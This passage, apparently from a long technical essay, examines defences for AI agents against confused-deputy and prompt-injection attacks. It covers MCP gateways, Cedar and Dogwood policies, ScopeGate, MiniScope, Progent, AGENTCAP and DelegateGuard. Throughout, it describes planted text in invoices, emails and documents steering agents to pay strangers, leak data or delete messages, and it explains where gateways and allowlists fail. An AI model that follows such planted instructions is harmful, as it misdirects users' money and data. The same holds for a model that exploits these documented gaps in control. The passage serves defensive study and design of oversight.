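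The proxy must also set the cookie that allows the process to continue only after the user approves. If it set the cookie earlier, an attacker could skip the consent page. Requiring consent for each client closes this route to the user's files, provided that users notice when an unfamiliar client asks for access. It does not help when the user has rightly approved a client and that client's agent later reads a stranger's document.

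### Why a gateway must not forward tokens

MCP does not allow a gateway to avoid these problems by passing each client's token unchanged to the service behind it. When an MCP server calls another service, it must use a separate token.

Forwarding a token is risky because anyone who holds it can usually use it. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use the token at the others. The service behind the gateway may also assume that the gateway has already checked the token. Or it may record the request under the wrong identity, which would make it hard for investigators to find out which client made the request.

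Audience checks limit where a token works. As Dissanayaka explains, the client names the intended server when it requests a token, and the authorization server writes that name into the token as its audience. Any other server should refuse the token. A token for the file store would fail at the payment service, even if both services trusted the same authorization server.

Dissanayaka calls the ban on forwarding tokens a direct defence against confused deputy failures, but a separate token can also cause such a failure if its permissions are too broad. Suppose a gateway accepts a token from one merchant, then contacts the payment service with a credential that covers every merchant. The payment service can no longer identify which merchant the request came from, and a mistake in the gateway could change another merchant's account. The gateway needs a credential limited to that merchant, or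 it must reliably send the merchant's identity with each request and the payment service must check it.

### One route's policy on another route's connection

The session fault Guan found in agentgateway shows how a gateway can apply a valid policy to the wrong service. The fault affected configurations with several services on different routes. A route is an address on the gateway with its own policy.

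Guan set up one route to a sensitive service with a deny-all policy and another to a permissive service with an allow-all policy. Before version 1.4.0, the deny-all policy did not stop a client from opening a session on the sensitive route. The client could then present that session's ID on the permissive route. The gateway applied the permissive policy but sent the tool call over the existing connection to the sensitive service.

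The gateway checked the call, and nobody had altered either policy. The fault was that the gateway used the session ID to choose the call's destination but the route to choose whether to allow it. A client could therefore pair a session ID for one destination with a route that allowed the call, much as Hardy's user combined the name of the billing file with the compiler's licence to write to it.

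Agentgateway's developers published an advisory that rated the fault 8.1 out of 10 for severity. From version 1.4.0, the gateway records which service each session belongs to and rejects any request in that session that selects a different service. The developers also added an automated test to catch the fault if a later change brings it back.

### What the stateless revision changes

The MCP revision released on 28 July 2026 removes the sessions that made this fault possible. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), it drops the session ID and the opening exchange that set up a connection. Each request now carries the protocol version and a description of what the client can do, so a gateway no longer has to send related requests over the same connection.

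Agentgateway supports both versions, and clients that use the previous one still have sessions, so it still needs the repair. The revision also does not fix the faults in request translation and body inspection, because they do not depend on sessions.

Some services still have to remember things between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Under the new revision, the server creates an identifier for that data, called a handle, and receives it back as an ordinary tool argument. If the server checked only the handle, anyone who obtained or guessed another user's handle could reach that user's data. The protocol therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends, but does not require, that servers store each handle with the user's verified identity and reject it from anyone else.

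That recommendation protects one user from another, but it does not help when an agent holds several handles for the same user and planted text leads it to choose the wrong one. The model writes the handle as an argument, and a gateway that doesn't resolve the handle to an object can't apply a rule about that object.

The July revision also tightens authorization in six ways, none of which introduces a new concept (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). For example, when an authorization server identifies itself in a response, the client must now check that it is the expected one. A client also can't reuse credentials from one authorization server with another. These rules make it harder to confuse one server with another, but they don't cover what an agent does with a valid token.

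noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* reports that the revision discourages the older method of registering unknown clients automatically but keeps it for compatibility. The preferred replacement is a web address that serves as the client's ID and leads to a description of the client. An unknown client can still identify itself this way without prior arrangement, so a proxy that presents all its clients under one ID still has to ask the user about each of them.

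## Allowlist policy engines

A gateway that nobody can bypass or alter still needs rules that block the right calls. An allowlist policy engine is the part of a gateway that permits a call only if written rules allow the tool and its argument values. Amazon sells one called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available on 3 March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic tested with the payout example, has a much smaller one.

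### A refund request at Amazon's gateway

Administrators write AgentCore's rules in Cedar, and each rule permits or forbids an action. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a rule's scope names a principal, an action and a resource, and its condition can refer to the tool's arguments and to facts in the caller's OAuth token. In Amazon's refund example, the action is the refund tool and the resource is the gateway, so details such as a customer's tier or a bank account belong in the condition.

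When a call arrives, the engine evaluates every rule that applies to it. If any forbid rule matches, the engine refuses the call. Otherwise, it allows the call if at least one permit rule matches and refuses it if none does. An engine with no rules therefore refuses everything, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* points out.

Two of Amazon's examples make a small refund policy when combined. In one, AWS permits a refund of less than $500 if the username in the token is "refund-agent". In the other, AWS forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order. The engine would decide four sample requests as follows:

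| User in token | Amount | Age of order | Permit rule matches | Forbid rule matches | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| refund-agent | $120 | 30 days | Yes | No | Allow |
| refund-agent | $500 | 30 days | No | No | Refuse |
| refund-agent | $120 | 100 days | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Someone else | $120 | 30 days | No | No | Refuse |

The username comes from a signed token, so planted text can't change it. The current time comes from the system that runs the engine. The model writes the amount and the order date, so a false date could defeat the 90-day rule. Neither rule restricts who receives the money, so if the tool let the model choose the destination, a $499 refund to a stranger would satisfy the policy.

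These rules also determine which tools the gateway lists for the agent. The refund tool stays on the list for "refund-agent" because the engine would allow some refunds. For any other user, no amount or date could satisfy the permit rule, so the gateway can leave the tool out.

Because forbid rules take priority, a security team can set a limit that later permit rules can't override. If the team forbids payouts to unlisted accounts, those payouts stay blocked even if a colleague later adds a broad permit rule. But a careless forbid rule can also block actions the team meant to allow. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 to gold customers, but a second forbids refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers, so gold customers get no refunds.

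### Why Cedar has no loops or memory

Cedar has no loops, and its rules can't store anything between requests. A program with loops might take a long time or never finish, which would be a serious fault in a check that every tool call has to wait for. According to AWS, Cedar evaluates policies in linear time in common cases.

These restrictions also make it possible to prove what a policy allows. *SymCert*, a paper on verifying the software that analyses Cedar policies, explains that Cedar's designers made the language easy to translate into logical formulas that a solver can decide. The translation is meant to be sound and complete, so the solver should find every real violation and report no false ones.

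Suppose a merchant wants to be sure that payouts can go only to its verified accounts. Let V be the set of those accounts. The merchant needs this statement to be true:

For every request q that the policy allows, if q calls the payout tool, then account(q) ∈ V.

The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning an allowed payout request whose account is outside V. If none exists, the statement holds for every possible account number, including strings that testers might not try.

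The engine stores no state, so identical requests always get the same decision. This also holds for the 90-day rule, because the current time counts as part of the request. If a rule could depend on earlier requests, the solver would have to consider every possible history as well as every possible request.

A rule that checks one call at a time cannot take into account what the agent has already done. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an Amazon article, gives three cases in which every call passes such a check. An agent looks up a customer, invents a different account number, and transfers money to it. Another makes dozens of trades in a loop, although its total exposure has already passed the risk limit. A third approves an insurance claim and denies the same claim seconds later.

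### Rules about earlier calls

Amazon responded in August with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Dogwood's rules can refer to the agent's earlier calls and their results. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine permits a share sale only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour.

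A similar rule could require the account in a transfer to match the one the lookup tool returned, which would stop the transfer to an invented account. The rule would help against planted text only if the lookup tool reads records that a stranger can't edit.

Dogwood can also express a rule that bars an agent from contacting outsiders once it has read confidential data. Like Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session, this rule would stop many leaks without having to judge why the model wrote the call, but it would also block some legitimate work.

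Cedar's formal analysis doesn't work on policies with these conditions, which is why Amazon says it created a separate language. The engine also needs a reliable record of past calls. Amazon's service ends active sessions when an administrator adds or updates a history-based rule, because the recorded history may no longer fit the new rules. This is the remedy suggested earlier for long conversations. The new rule takes effect quickly, but the agent has to start again with an empty history.

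According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a Dogwood rule can also use a content filter's score for how closely a request resembles a prompt attack. The rule applies the score consistently, but the score can be wrong, so an administrator who relies on it loses the certainty of checking an account number against a list.

### ScopeGate's checks

ScopeGate doesn't have a general language for rules. It puts every call through the same short procedure, using settings that the operator wrote and trusted information from the application. Mellafe Zuvic gives the order:

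1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool. ScopeGate refuses unknown tools and misspelled names.
2. **Argument values.** If the policy has a list for an argument, the value must be on it.
3. **Amount.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. **Protection against repeats.** For tools that need it, the application must supply an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request.
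5. **Default refusal.** ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed every check, and an error at any point counts as a refusal.

The planted payout request passes the first check because the merchant wants its agent to have the payout tool. It fails the second because the stranger's account is not on the merchant's list, which contained one account in the test. The amount and the idempotency key don't affect this result.

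An operator can still leave gaps in such a policy. In the published procedure, ScopeGate refuses unlisted tools by default, but it doesn't check an argument unless the operator wrote a list for it. A refund rule with a ceiling but no list of destinations would allow refunds up to the ceiling to anyone.

ScopeGate's procedure confirms that a key is present but doesn't compare it with earlier keys, so the check for repeats depends on other software. If the application created a new key for every call the model wrote, an agent stuck in a loop could make the same payment many times.

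### What ScopeGate's tests measured

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 fixed variants of forbidden calls. Some disguised a permitted value with invisible characters, look-alike letters or changes of case. Others used the wrong data type, altered the tool's name, supplied strange amounts or left out the idempotency key. ScopeGate allowed none of them after the "not a number" bug was repaired.

In a second test, a GLM-5.2 model played the attacker for 40 rounds and learned the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Of the other 11 rounds, nine produced malformed output and two produced harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed.

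The test of legitimate calls was even smaller. Two models made five each, and ScopeGate allowed all ten. In a separate check with Latam-GPT, it also allowed all four authorized actions.

The same researcher designed the gateway, wrote its policy and chose the attacks, and all the payments were simulated. Mellafe Zuvic says that the zeros apply only to these variants, this attacker and this number of rounds, and calls for outside testing. Ten legitimate calls are too few to estimate with any precision how often ScopeGate would wrongly refuse legitimate requests. Even a gateway that wrongly refused a quarter of them would have about a 6% chance of allowing ten in a row (0.75¹⁰).

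ScopeGate compares the account with a list of one, so a disguised account number fails because it is a different string. This makes the results against attackers less surprising. The tests are good evidence that the code makes this comparison correctly, which matters because an earlier version had a bug. They are weaker evidence about whether a business could write complete lists for all its tools. An attack also counts as successful only if the policy forbids the call, so the tests can't detect harm from calls the policy permits.

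### Two identical calls

The main argument against allowlists is that a rule that permits an action when the user wants it also permits the action when planted text prompts it. If the engine's entire input is the same tool name, arguments and token in both cases, it must reach the same decision.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OAuth. A scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, and the server can't distinguish between transfers that the scope permits. A rule about argument values is much narrower than a scope, but the same criticism applies to whatever the rule still allows.

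An allowlist can still work if it permits no call that is useful to an attacker, and the operator may be able to write such rules. For example, if the payout tool can send money only to the merchant's own accounts, a stranger who completely controls the model still receives nothing. The merchant doesn't need to know who requested a change of account, because every permitted account belongs to the merchant. The remaining risk, described earlier, is that planted text makes the agent switch to a verified account that the merchant is about to close.

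A list of suppliers gives somewhat weaker protection. It blocks payments to outsiders, but a supplier on the list could plant text in an invoice to get paid twice. The merchant could reduce this risk by having the gateway compare each payment with an approved purchase order, which the supplier didn't write.

Email is much harder to restrict with an allowlist. A support agent has to answer people who have never written before, so it can't work from a fixed list of recipients. If the rule allows any address, planted text can make the agent send the customer list to anyone. Even a short list may include the attacker, who could be a supplier or a customer with a legitimate reason to receive messages. The body of the email is also free text, so a rule can't list every acceptable message.

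The same problem arises when an agent publishes content, but the audience is larger. In the GitLost attack, the workflow's author had deliberately allowed the agent to comment on public issues. A list of approved recipients would not have helped, because anyone could read the comment.

Shi and colleagues show why it is hard to write a fixed rule for a general assistant. Sending an email is legitimate if the user asked the agent to send Alice an update. If the user asked only for a summary of unread messages, an attacker can use the same tool to leak them. A policy broad enough for every task also permits some attacks, while one written for a single task blocks the others. The obvious response is to change the permissions with the task.

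### Permissions for one task

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a gateway that starts with no permissions and works out the smallest set each plan needs. The agent submits the tool calls it intends to make. The gateway calculates which OAuth scopes they require, asks the user for any that are missing, and then checks each call against what the user granted. It keeps the real credentials away from the agent.

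MiniScope compares scopes using the services' public documentation. One scope is narrower than another if the methods, or individual operations, it permits are a subset of those the other permits. Often several scopes permit the same method, as with 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar. MiniScope therefore looks for the set of scopes that covers every planned call with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of methods it permits.

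The scope with the lowest cost isn't always the least risky. Suppose one scope permits five methods for reading a calendar, and another permits two for reading it and one for deleting it. If the plan needs only a reading method that both permit, MiniScope's default cost model favours the scope that can delete. Zhu and colleagues allow other cost models, which could assign deletion a higher cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

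Even a rough calculation like this can expose unnecessary permissions. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services and found six that requested more permissions than their listed tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, had access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra access let it change and delete messages, although it was advertised as read-only.

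In MiniScope's example of an attack, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event. The agent gets permission to read the mailbox and finds that the email contains a planted request to delete it afterwards. MiniScope then prompts the user for permission to send and to delete, which gives the user a chance to notice the deletion. But the user already expects a permission request for the reply, and might approve this one without reading it closely.

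If the planted text had asked the agent to send a copy of the inbox to a stranger, the agent's permission to send would have allowed it. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use another tool in the same permission group or change the arguments of a permitted call. MiniScope could limit a Slack permission to one recipient, but Zhu and colleagues kept its permissions coarse because they feared that users would tire of detailed questions and approve everything.

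Progent, the system with changing policies described earlier, does restrict arguments. In the task from Alice's email, once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, the policy allows Slack messages only to that name. Progent also limits how much planted text can influence its policy updates. A model first decides, without reading a tool call's result, whether the call might justify a policy change. A model reads the result and proposes new rules only if the answer is yes.

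A payout request hidden in a document would probably fail if the user had asked only for a summary, because the policy for that task should not include a payout tool. Limiting permissions to those the task needs answers the main argument whenever the planted action is unlike the task.

Progent works less well when an attack uses tools that resemble the ones the task needs. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues found that most of the remaining attacks used such tools, with very similar names and descriptions. Handwritten rules based on knowledge of which tools to trust stopped these attacks too.

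Some attacks stay entirely within the task. Two attacks in AgentDojo, the other benchmark, lead a travel agent to book a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues left both out of all their AgentDojo tests, because an attacker who controls the hotel information could achieve the same result by changing it, and even a person couldn't tell. That is a reasonable limit on what to expect from a gateway, but the exclusion means that Progent's low scores on AgentDojo don't cover the kind of attack that the main argument is about.

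*Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, which grants permission for specific operations in the user's request instead of for whole scopes. In its tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that dividing a request into permitted operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends measuring wrong refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

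The request "pay this month's invoices" contains no account numbers or amounts, because the user expects the agent to get them from the invoices. A policy based only on the request therefore can't list the correct values. If the policy takes the values from the invoices, it may include some that a stranger supplied.

### Spending limits

When an operator can't list the right values, a limit on the amount can at least reduce the loss. ScopeGate's ceiling and the $500 refund rule both apply to single calls, so an agent under a stranger's influence could make 20 refunds of $499 each, totaling $9,980. A limit on the running total would stop this.

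Such a limit is easy to get wrong. In an example that InfoQ takes from Amazon, a Dogwood policy caps total transfers at $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requests instead, makes the engine refuse the third transfer, which would bring the total to $6,000.

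The total also applies only within a session. AWS warns that the caller supplies the session ID and that a new session starts a new count. If a merchant's application opens a new session for every incoming email, a stranger who sends ten emails gets ten separate limits of $5,000. The merchant could group a day's emails into one session, or set a daily limit at the payment service, which would also count payments that didn't come from the agent.

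Limits work well for money because small losses are tolerable and amounts add up. But a limit on the number of messages wouldn't protect confidential information, because a single message can contain a whole customer list.

### Human approval

The remaining option is to ask a person. Zhu and colleagues describe products that ask about every call, only about risky ones, once at the start, or never. Asking more often gives people more chances to notice an attack, but makes each request easier to ignore. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

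Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic tested this more directly in a controlled study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company for a coding exercise. Each session included one permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

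Anthropic published these results to support a change to its product, in which a model-based classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, so people may be more careful with their own files or money. Still, the study is large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

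Fatigue also affects the allowlist, because users write rules to avoid being asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which is almost the same as allowing every command. Claude Code now ignores such broad rules when the classifier is in use.

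The results support reserving human approval for a few important actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

Even early in a session, the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so asking for approval less often isn't enough. A reviewer also needs a way to check the request without relying on the agent's account of it. For a payout change this is easy, since a merchant knows whether it has opened a new bank account. For a supplier's new account, the reviewer can call the supplier on a number already on file. For an email or a public comment, the reviewer has to read the whole text and recognise anything confidential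 in it, which can take almost as long as writing the message.

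## Designs that pass capabilities

A capability design limits which objects an agent can act on before the model writes a call, whereas allowlists and human reviewers check the call afterward. A capability both names an object and carries the right to use it, so someone with no right to change a file has no reference to that file to give the agent.

### The compiler with capabilities

Hardy worked out this solution for the Tymshare compiler. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, STAT. Anyone who ran the compiler would give it another capability, for the debugging output file. The compiler would write statistics using its own capability and debugging output using the user's.

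A user could overwrite the billing records only by passing the compiler a capability for BILL, which ordinary users don't have. Typing the name BILL would not give the compiler access to the file, because the compiler no longer looks up files by name. This arrangement also protects STAT, which narrowing the compiler's licence could not do.

Tymshare's fix, the system call for choosing between two authorities, still used one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write to and another to authorize the writing. A capability combines the user's choice of file with the user's permission to write to it, and this works for any number of parties. Hardy later helped build KeyKOS, an operating system based on this principle, and reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists. But some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms lost more from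 the combined disadvantages than they gained. Adding capabilities to AI agents carries the same risk, because nearly all their tools expect names and passwords.

### References, keys and tokens

Miller and colleagues list seven properties that separate capability systems from other kinds of access control. Two matter most for confused deputies. A system has "no designation without authority" if picking out an object always gives the program the right to use it. It has "no ambient authority" if a program must select the permission it relies on.

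A system with the first property also has the second. Every request has to designate its object, so if the designation can't be separated from the permission, making the request already selects the permission. Physical keys have only the second property. Someone with a ring of keys must select one to open a door, but can point at a door without having its key. A deputy that works with keys must keep track of what each one is for to avoid confusion.

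Miller and colleagues classify signed certificates with keys. A certificate can specify a resource and a permitted kind of access, but anyone can copy the resource's name from it without gaining any right. They think a program can still use certificates safely if each one arrives with the request it is meant for and the program records what each certificate is for.

Most agent designs that use the word "capability" issue signed tokens or keep a table of permissions, so they resemble keys more than Hardy's references. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) say this about CapScope, their own system for restricting programming agents. They call it a reference monitor because the model still names files as text and a table outside the model decides whether to allow access.

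*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) comes closer to the original idea. Its agent acts by writing programs in Scala, and the compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. A restricted version of the language bars features that would let code hide a capability from the compiler, so a function whose type lists no capabilities can't use any.

### The theorem on capabilities

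Rajani and colleagues tested how much protection references give by adding capability rules to their small programming language. Whenever code computes a reference that permits writing, the rules stop the program unless the code is trusted enough to use that reference. An adversary therefore can't leave a reference to a protected cell for the deputy to pick up, so the attack on the compiler fails.

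Their other three attacks still succeed, because the deputy already has the reference.

The theorem gives conditions under which capabilities stop every confused deputy attack. Let A be the set of protected cells that the adversary wants to change but can't write to directly. The program is free from such attacks, apart from its endorsed commands, if both of these conditions hold:

1. No deputy code, other than endorsed code, contains a write reference to a cell in A.
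2. No memory cell contains such a reference when the program starts.

In the proof, a deputy could get a reference to a cell in A only from its own code, from memory or from the adversary. The conditions prevent the first two, and the capability rules prevent the third. The deputy therefore never writes to a cell in A, so the adversary has no influence there.

Rajani and colleagues call these conditions "extremely strong" and say they make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. The conditions exclude even a harmless deputy that writes the number 1 to a protected cell whatever the adversary does. A deputy that meets them is safe because it can't change anything the adversary couldn't change alone.

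### Why a useful agent holds protected references

People usually deploy an agent to do things that outsiders can't. An agent that pays invoices must be able to move the merchant's money, which the people who write the invoices can't do. The agent therefore holds a protected reference, so the theorem no longer covers it.

Capabilities would still stop some attacks on the merchant. Suppose the merchant asks the agent to copy a supplier's new bank details from an invoice, and gives it a reference only to that supplier's record. Planted text can't make the agent change the merchant's own payout setting instead, because the agent has no reference to that setting. But if the merchant asks the agent to update the payout setting, the agent needs a reference to it, and a stranger's document can still supply the account number.

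The merchant can reduce this problem by choosing references that leave fewer details for a stranger to supply. For example, the merchant could pick a supplier from a verified list, and the application could give the agent a reference that pays only that supplier's account, up to a limit. The payment tool would then have no field for an account number. An invoice could still inflate the amount, but the money would go to the supplier the merchant had picked. This works only if the merchant knows whom to pay before the agent starts reading.

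### How AGENTCAP issues a token

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a gateway that issues a signed token for each tool call. The model proposes a call and declares an intent, which it picks from a fixed list. A wrapper around the tools passes the request to a policy engine, which issues the token only if seven checks succeed:

1. The engine has not sandboxed the agent, meaning cut off its access after suspicious behaviour.
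2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Sensitive arguments come from acceptable sources.
4. The policy allows the declared intent for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for any actions that must come first.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others held in the session, such as one for reading sensitive data and one for contacting outsiders.

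The last check stops a leak only if expired tokens still count as held. Otherwise an agent could read the data, wait for the token to expire, and then ask for permission to send while the data is still in its conversation.

In the sample banking policy, the tool for sending money accepts two intents, paying a bill and sending a payment. The agent must check the balance first, and the recipient is a sensitive argument. The resulting token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

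The signed token records the agent, session, action, resource, intent, expiry time and number of calls allowed, along with details for auditing. A separate gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token is still valid, has calls left, belongs to the agent presenting it, and matches the requested action and resource. Each step takes less than 0.2 milliseconds.

The token has no field for the recipient, and the resource in the sample policy is the bank account's transfers in general. The engine checks the recipient before it issues the token, but the design then relies on the wrapper to send the same recipient to the tool. A fault like the one in agentgateway's request conversion could cause the tool to receive a different recipient. If the token also recorded the recipient, the gateway could detect the mismatch.

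The trust score starts at 0.8. Each refusal or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.274, below the level at which the sample policy revokes everything and sandboxes the agent. This limits an attacker who keeps trying, but it also lets a stranger disrupt the agent. The sample rule for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so a single refusal would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56 and block all payments until the agent had 79 normal outcomes.

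### The check on sensitive arguments

AGENTCAP's third check deals with the planted account number. Whoever writes the policy marks the user's instruction and certain fields in the company's own records as trusted, and free text from documents and tools as untrusted. While the agent works, AGENTCAP records where values came from. It rejects a sensitive argument if the value appeared only in untrusted text.

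Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and planted text in a transaction record supplies a stranger's account. The model proposes a payment to that account, with bill payment as the declared intent. The tool is in the catalogue, the intent is allowed, the agent has checked the balance, and no forbidden combination arises. The call fails only the check on the recipient's source. If the user had typed the same account number into the request, the payment would have gone through, even if the number also appeared in an untrusted document.

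This check looks for the value, so it misses an attack that only influences a choice between trusted values, such as the merchant's two verified accounts. It can also block legitimate actions. When a new supplier's account number appears only on the invoice, AGENTCAP treats it like a stranger's unless someone has marked that field as trusted, which would also let a forged invoice through.

### Delegation that can only narrow

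Agents often pass part of a job to other agents. In AGENTCAP, an agent that holds a token can issue a child token to a worker in the same session, provided a rule allows agents of its type to delegate to agents of the worker's type. The child token must keep the parent's action and resource. If b is the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed, the child's values b′, e′ and d′ must satisfy:

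b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

The gateway checks every signature from the worker's token back to the one the policy engine issued, and refuses the call if any token in the chain is revoked. Because d falls at each step, it limits the chain's length. In controlled tests, AGENTCAP refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

In *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), a trusted component called an adapter starts the chain by creating a root capability from the task the user has authorized. In the prototype, the adapter uses templates to do this. The capability specifies who holds it, for what purpose, which kinds of data it covers, which operations it permits, and which destinations, or "sinks", the data may reach. An agent can pass on any part of the capability but can't add to it.

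In the DelegateGuard example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent delegates the formatting to a worker. The worker's capability lets it send text only to the user. The contract contains a planted instruction to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address, and DelegateGuard blocks this because the address isn't among the worker's permitted destinations.

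DelegateGuard can narrow a worker's permissions more than AGENTCAP because it can remove individual destinations and kinds of data. AGENTCAP's child token must keep the same action and resource. Revoking a capability in DelegateGuard also revokes everything derived from it, so a worker that starts late can't act on a task the user has already cancelled.

In the main comparison, which tested complete workflows with scripted agents, these refinements didn't reduce leaks any further than a simple list of allowed destinations did. Data leaked in 73% of attacks without a defence, and in 20% with either DelegateGuard or the list. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, where it refused actions that the list allowed. In five of these, a worker tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination.

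All the remaining leaks came from a code-review workflow, where the agent's proper job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a gateway that ignores a message's content and size cannot avoid such leaks, because it must reach the same decision about a harmless comment and one full of secrets when everything else matches. GitLost exploited the same weakness. Stopping such a leak requires a check on the content, or a trusted decision about what the agent may disclose.

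### AGENTCAP's results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. The attack success rate counts attacker-directed actions that the agent carried out, not attempts that the gateway refused.

| Benchmark | Model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | Attack success with AGENTCAP | Fall in clean-task success |
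| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The last column shows how many more tasks the agent failed when nobody was attacking it. On AgentDojo's 97 such tasks, GPT-4o failed three more with AGENTCAP than without it, and GPT-5.4 failed seven more. The InjecAgent test had 51 such tasks, of which GPT-4o failed two more and GPT-5.4 one more. Under attack, GPT-4o completed slightly more of AgentDojo's user tasks with AGENTCAP (74.88%) than without it (73.61%).

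Three kinds of attack still succeeded with GPT-4o. Some aimed only to make the agent write a particular answer, which no gateway on tool calls can stop. Others used a tool argument that the policy didn't treat as sensitive. In the rest, the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

Because of these gaps, GPT-5.4's scores of zero can't be credited to the gateway alone. A gateway can't block a written answer, so GPT-5.4 must also have resisted, or failed at, the attacks that aimed to produce one. A different attack on GPT-5.4 might exploit the gaps that GPT-4o exposed.

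Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of two or three tasks could be chance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand for each group of tools. They froze the policies before the tests and included no rules aimed at particular attack texts. But while writing the policies they could read descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks, whereas a company would have to write rules for requests it hasn't seen. No attacker adapted to the defence, for example by looking for unlabelled fields, so a determined attacker may succeed more often than these results show.

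### The comparison with Progent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent, the system in which a model writes the policy for each task, on the same 949 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o. They report that the two systems matched on attack success, but that the agent completed more tasks with AGENTCAP (78.35% of clean tasks and 74.88% of tasks under attack) than with Progent (68.04% and 59.64%).

They attribute the difference to Progent restricting arguments to values the model predicted from the task. A legitimate call with an unexpected value then fails, whereas AGENTCAP accepts any value that appears in a trusted source.

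If Progent matched AGENTCAP's attack success rate of 5.09%, it did worse than in the tests by Shi and colleagues, where the rate fell to 1.0% and the agent stayed useful. But the rerun included the two travel attacks that Shi and colleagues had left out, and its undefended agent was more vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 45.63% compared with 39.9% in the earlier tests.

The comparison also tests AGENTCAP policies that people wrote for known groups of tools against Progent policies that a model wrote during each task. That is a fair test for a company with a few stable tools and the staff to write rules for them. It is less informative about a general assistant, for which Progent was designed, because it leaves out the work of writing and maintaining AGENTCAP's policies.

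### Whether a token on request is ambient authority

AGENTCAP's policy stays the same from task to task, and its engine issues a token for any request that fits it. The model writes the request by naming a tool and an object, the software obtains a token, and the action goes ahead. A critic could argue that this is ambient authority with an extra step, because nobody entitled to choose the permission has chosen it.

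Miller and colleagues' analysis of an older design supports this argument. In that design, an "oracle" grants capabilities to any qualified party that asks, and they draw each party as though it already held everything the oracle would grant. By the same reasoning, an agent that uses AGENTCAP already holds every permission that the policy would grant on request. A 30-second limit makes little difference if the agent can ask again.

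The declared intent doesn't help either, because the model supplies it, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge. In one of their scenarios, tokens limited only by lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before the limits ran out, while the full version of AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls.

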